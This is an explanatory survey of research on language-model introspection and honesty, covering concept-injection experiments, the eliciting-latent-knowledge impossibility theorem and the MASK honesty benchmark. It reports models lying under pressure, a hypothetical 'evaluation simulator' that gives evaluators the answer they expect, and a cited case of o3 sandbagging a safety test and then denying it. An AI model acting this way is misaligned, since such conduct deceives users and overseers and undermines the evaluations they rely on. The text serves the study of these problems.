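In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported a detection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. It gave no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. When it named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, which was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B.

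If the models could read the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. The models may sometimes guess correctly only because the injected pattern makes them more likely to produce the word for that concept.

Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in about 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the original question more often than to these, so some real detection seems to remain.

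Zou, Sun and colleagues published a stricter version in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Only the start of its answer counted, so it could not learn anything from its own output. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six ways of labelling the positions.

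| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.49 | 89.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.31 | 62.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.95 | 87.78 |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13.33% of trials without an injection. A low false-alarm rate in one format therefore does not guarantee a low rate in another.

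Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. In each model they identified 32 "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that affect which position it names. When they combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%.

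When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to the activity they had without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information about a position. So a network can contain information about a change while the model answers that there was none.

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel object that such results could come from a general mechanism for detecting anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. This reply seems fair for the statement "something changed at position 6", but it gives much less support to a statement about what a model is thinking.

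*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes a more extreme failure to report. It finds that a model can carry an injected pain state that changes its behaviour and that researchers can still detect where the answer is formed. Researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. But apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports than the controls did.

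All these injections are artificial, and models may handle their ordinary states differently. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that the two cases are connected, because the parts of a model that detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise naturally. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without extra training.

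### Which axioms would these errors break?

If we treat the model's internal state as the belief Bp, and its report as a sincere statement of what it believes about that state, two basic kinds of error are possible.

| State | Report | In the logic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Denied | Bp and B¬Bp | Opus 4.1 denies the "ocean" injection |
| Absent | Claimed | BBp and ¬Bp | A model reports an injection that never took place |

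If a model's beliefs are consistent, it violates positive introspection when it denies a state it is in. When it claims a state it is not in, it violates BBp → Bp, which follows in KD45 from negative introspection and D. Qwen makes both errors when it says "apple" after an injection of another concept, because it claims a thought it does not have and misses the injected one.

This mapping is loose, partly because an activation pattern may not be a belief. In the logic, p must be a sentence that can be true or false, and "ocean" is only a concept. KD45 guarantees self-knowledge only about beliefs. An agent can be wrong about its own temperature, or about which parts of its network are active, just as it can be wrong about a lamp. If the ocean pattern is not a belief, the model's denial is an ordinary false belief and breaks none of the axioms.

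A model may also fail to report what it has registered. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their models denied that an injection had occurred. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers suppressed this signal. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. In such cases the problem could be the step from self-knowledge to speech, which the logic of belief does not describe.

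Timing is another difficulty. The formula Bp → BBp concerns a single moment, but a model answers after it has read the question. If reading the question changed the model's state, the model could report its new state correctly and seem to be wrong about the old one.

Self-reports would be easier to judge if they described states that anyone with access to the network can check. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to report such states. Some models send each piece of text through a few of their many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and Geiping asks which expert ranked highest for a particular word. In one model there are 256 to choose from, so a guess is rarely right, and the correct answer is recorded. Geiping contrasts this with probes for states such as mood, which are themselves interpretations that researchers have fitted to data.

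But knowing which expert handled a word is very different from knowing what one believes. The probabilities that Yamin and colleagues elicited are the closest to beliefs of the states in these experiments, because they are about the world and should guide what the model does. They are also the hardest to verify, since no one has an independent record of what the model believed about a patient.

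## A weather reporter trained to state its beliefs

Yamin and colleagues knew which patients were ill, but developers may want to question a system when they know neither what it believes nor the right answer. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC identified this problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The task is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check.

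In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically and prove that feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee success. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather after reading reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Users may also ask whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record.

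### Observable and latent variables

A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, which show what directly affects what. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what an agent chooses, and utility variables describe its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

In the weather diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects things such as temperature. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the reporter's answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the answer, because the reporter doesn't see the sun, or to the reward, because developers cannot base feedback on something they don't observe.

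A variable is observable for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the developers. The system may observe more than they do, or make better use of the same data. For example, a drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from its laser scans, while a person who receives the same scans may be unable to interpret them.

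Conditions can also change. If the wind gauge jams, it shows "no wind" whatever the weather. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that selects a policy (a way of answering) for each possible change in conditions. An agent is robustly capable if the policy it selects always earns the highest possible expected reward. Suppose the developers check answers about wind against another weather station. A robustly capable reporter that learns its own gauge has jammed will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other measurements, or from how windy it usually is.

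### Belief as a causal model

Friedl and colleagues represent the reporter's beliefs as a second causal model, which may differ from the true one. If we give every variable in the model a value, we get something like a possible world. A KD45 agent either considers a world possible or rules it out, but a causal model gives each world a probability.

A causal model also represents what would happen if something interfered with the world. Suppose two reporters agree on how likely each combination of wind and gauge reading is, but one believes that wind moves the gauge and the other believes that the gauge causes the wind. They will make the same predictions on ordinary days. If somebody jams the gauge at zero, only the second will conclude that the air is still. A set of possible worlds doesn't capture this difference.

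An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent's model makes most probable. Writing Pr_A for the agent's probabilities and o for what it observes, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

So a truthful answer is accurate, and an honest one has fidelity. The definition of honesty compares the answer with the agent's model, not with what the agent thinks it believes, so it doesn't depend on sincerity. A reporter that misjudged its own beliefs would count as dishonest, even if it had no wish to mislead anyone.

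This is a weaker kind of belief than the one in KD45. Suppose the reporter gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and fog 25%. Its honest answer is "sunshine", although it has not ruled out cloud or fog. Van Ditmarsch would call this bluffing.

Honest answers can even contradict each other. Suppose the reporter gives a 60% chance of sunshine in the morning and, independently, a 60% chance in the afternoon. The chance of both is 36%. If asked whether it will be sunny in the morning, in the afternoon and in both, it will honestly answer "yes", "yes" and "no".

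### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who has to rely on linesmen for offside calls. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When he follows one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he ignores a correct report and makes the wrong call. He is honest too. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but held a false model of the situation.

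Honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem occurs. This requires two conditions:

- The agent's observations must settle the answer, so that for every report that can occur, one value of the variable has probability 1 in the true model.
- The agent must be capable enough. By a theorem of Richens and Everitt, the closer an agent comes to robust capability, the closer its model comes to the true one. Once its model gives the true value a probability above one half, its best guess is correct.

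Under these conditions, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The weather reporter will seldom meet the first condition, because the same temperature, rainfall and wind can occur with or without sunshine. When it doesn't, no policy can be truthful every time, but there is always an honest one.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. If a referee earns a reward for each correct call, and an infallible video review checks every call after the match, his best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely correct.

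### The impossibility theorem

Developers have no infallible way to check whether it is sunny, so an evaluator judges the reporter's answers from what it can observe. The evaluator, which may be the developers themselves or some other mechanism, rewards an answer that matches its best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it always gives the answer that the evaluator believes to be true.

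The theorem has four conditions:

1. The reward in training is the evaluator's verdict, based on its best guess.
2. The evaluator never makes a mistake under the training conditions.
3. It does make mistakes under some other conditions.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions. In other words, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

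If all four hold, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider two goals, giving the answer that is most likely to be true and giving the evaluator's answer. By condition 2, these answers are the same throughout training, so the same policies are best for both goals.
2. Now consider an agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues the second goal. Under the training conditions its policies are also best for the first goal, so it is robustly capable there.
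3. By condition 4, training may produce this agent.
4. By condition 3, the evaluator is wrong under some other conditions. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model makes a different answer more likely. It is therefore dishonest.

More feedback under the same conditions would not help, because the honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward on every question.

To see where they diverge, suppose the developers judge sunshine from rainfall alone. During training, every dry day was sunny. The reporter then starts work in a region where most dry days are sunny but cool dry days are overcast.

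| Day | Actual sky | Developers' verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, wet | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast |
| Training, dry | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Later, warm and dry | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Later, cool and dry | Overcast | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny |

In the last row, both reporters believe the sky is overcast, but the simulator's answer is "sunny". The developers would accept that answer and mark the honest reporter wrong. The same could happen with questions about wind if the gauge jammed and the developers didn't notice.

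Further training in the new region would make the problem worse. A second theorem shows that every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluators make "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Unpredictable mistakes by the developers are less harmful, since the agent cannot learn to exploit them.

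"Impossibility" is a strong word for the first theorem, which shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. The result depends mostly on condition 4, and Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know. The theorem therefore limits what developers can guarantee, but a training method could still produce honest agents nearly always. The developers would need some reason to expect this besides the agent's good performance in training.

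### Assumptions and remaining remedies

Friedl and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions:

- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them. If nothing in the agent's model corresponded to sunshine, it would be unclear what an honest answer about sunshine was.
- The agent is never wrong about what it observes, which excludes a Byzantine agent with false entries in its log.
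- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it observes too little. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic.
- For the results on learnable mistakes and on when honesty and truthfulness coincide, the agent's answers must not affect anything else that influences its reward. This suits weather reports better than news reports that move share prices. The impossibility theorem doesn't need this assumption.

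The first three make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so dropping them would not rescue training by feedback alone.

One remedy is to give the evaluator better instruments, which would remove condition 3. A sunshine recorder would let the evaluator check the weather reporter's statements, as the telescope let Galle check the prediction of Neptune. Friedl and colleagues doubt, however, that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

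Another remedy is to use evidence from inside the system. On the cool dry day, the simulator's answer conflicts with its own model. If developers could read that model, they could reward answers that match it, and their feedback would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this, but they note that AI systems may not have beliefs in an interpretable form. Singh raised much the same difficulty about checking FIPA's sincerity rule. Concept injection shows that some reports depend on internal states, but it does not show that researchers can find and read a belief about sunshine.

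Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honesty, but these solve a different problem from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. This works because the seller actually hands over the item. In ELK, the system should answer honestly after training, when nobody rewards it for doing so.

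### Measuring honesty with MASK

Developers also need a way to measure honesty. Ordinary tests of factual knowledge measure accuracy, so a model that knows more can look more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else.

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

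1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press release.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief. Otherwise it has no belief.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

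The model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts. Evasive answers and cases without a belief do not count as lies, and the honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

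This pattern has since weakened. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most fitted the old trend, but two were much more honest than it predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

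Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judges a false claim to be fairly harmless, it more often follows an instruction to assert that claim.

Scores also depend on what counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives a rate of 71.9% for an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1. But the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 figures come from a modified version of MASK, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is reasonable in principle, since someone playing a role isn't asserting the words, but it means we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the grading.

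### Does neutral questioning assume fidelity?

MASK does assume fidelity. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives to factual questions when it is not under pressure, so that answer is faithful by definition. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would therefore count as honest, just as the fruit seller who lies consistently passes a consistency check.

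The assumption seems reasonable for most of the questions in MASK. They concern facts that people can check, and a model has no obvious reason to misstate them in a neutral conversation. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. But these replies were also given without pressure, so using them to check the labels relies on the same assumption. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) offers slightly different evidence, because the model it describes often revealed what it knew in its written reasoning, even when its final answer left this out.

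Language models don't always answer direct questions faithfully. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it when asked.

The weather reporter example shows where the assumption fails. On questions the evaluator can judge correctly, the honest reporter and the simulator both say what they believe, so MASK would classify both correctly. On the cool dry day, the simulator would answer "sunny" every time, and MASK would record this as its belief and classify it as honest but mistaken. A high score on facts people can check is therefore weak evidence about a system's answers on matters they can't check.

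The scoring has other gaps:

- If a model makes a definite statement under pressure but has no stable belief, MASK does not count a lie, though Sakama and colleagues might call the statement bullshit. Scale Labs' *MASK* page acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise a model's score. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model.
- An agent that honestly gave its best guesses about morning and afternoon sunshine could fail the consistency check and so count as having no belief.
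- In 27% of the private examples, the prompt itself supplies the facts. MASK asks no neutral questions there and assumes that the model believes what the prompt told it.
- MASK checks only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that when a language model graded whole conversations, it often found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. Models sometimes lied about something other than the chosen proposition.

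*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also uses MASK, to test the effect of adjusting a model's internal activity. The adjustments raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

This kind of intervention doesn't rely on rewarding answers, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But it may have made the model more likely to say what it believes, or what a person would accept as true. These are usually the same on MASK's questions. A better test would use questions that the researchers can answer but the people who supplied the training feedback could not. For example, researchers could plant bugs in code that are too subtle for the engineers who graded the training examples to catch, then ask the model whether the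 code is correct.
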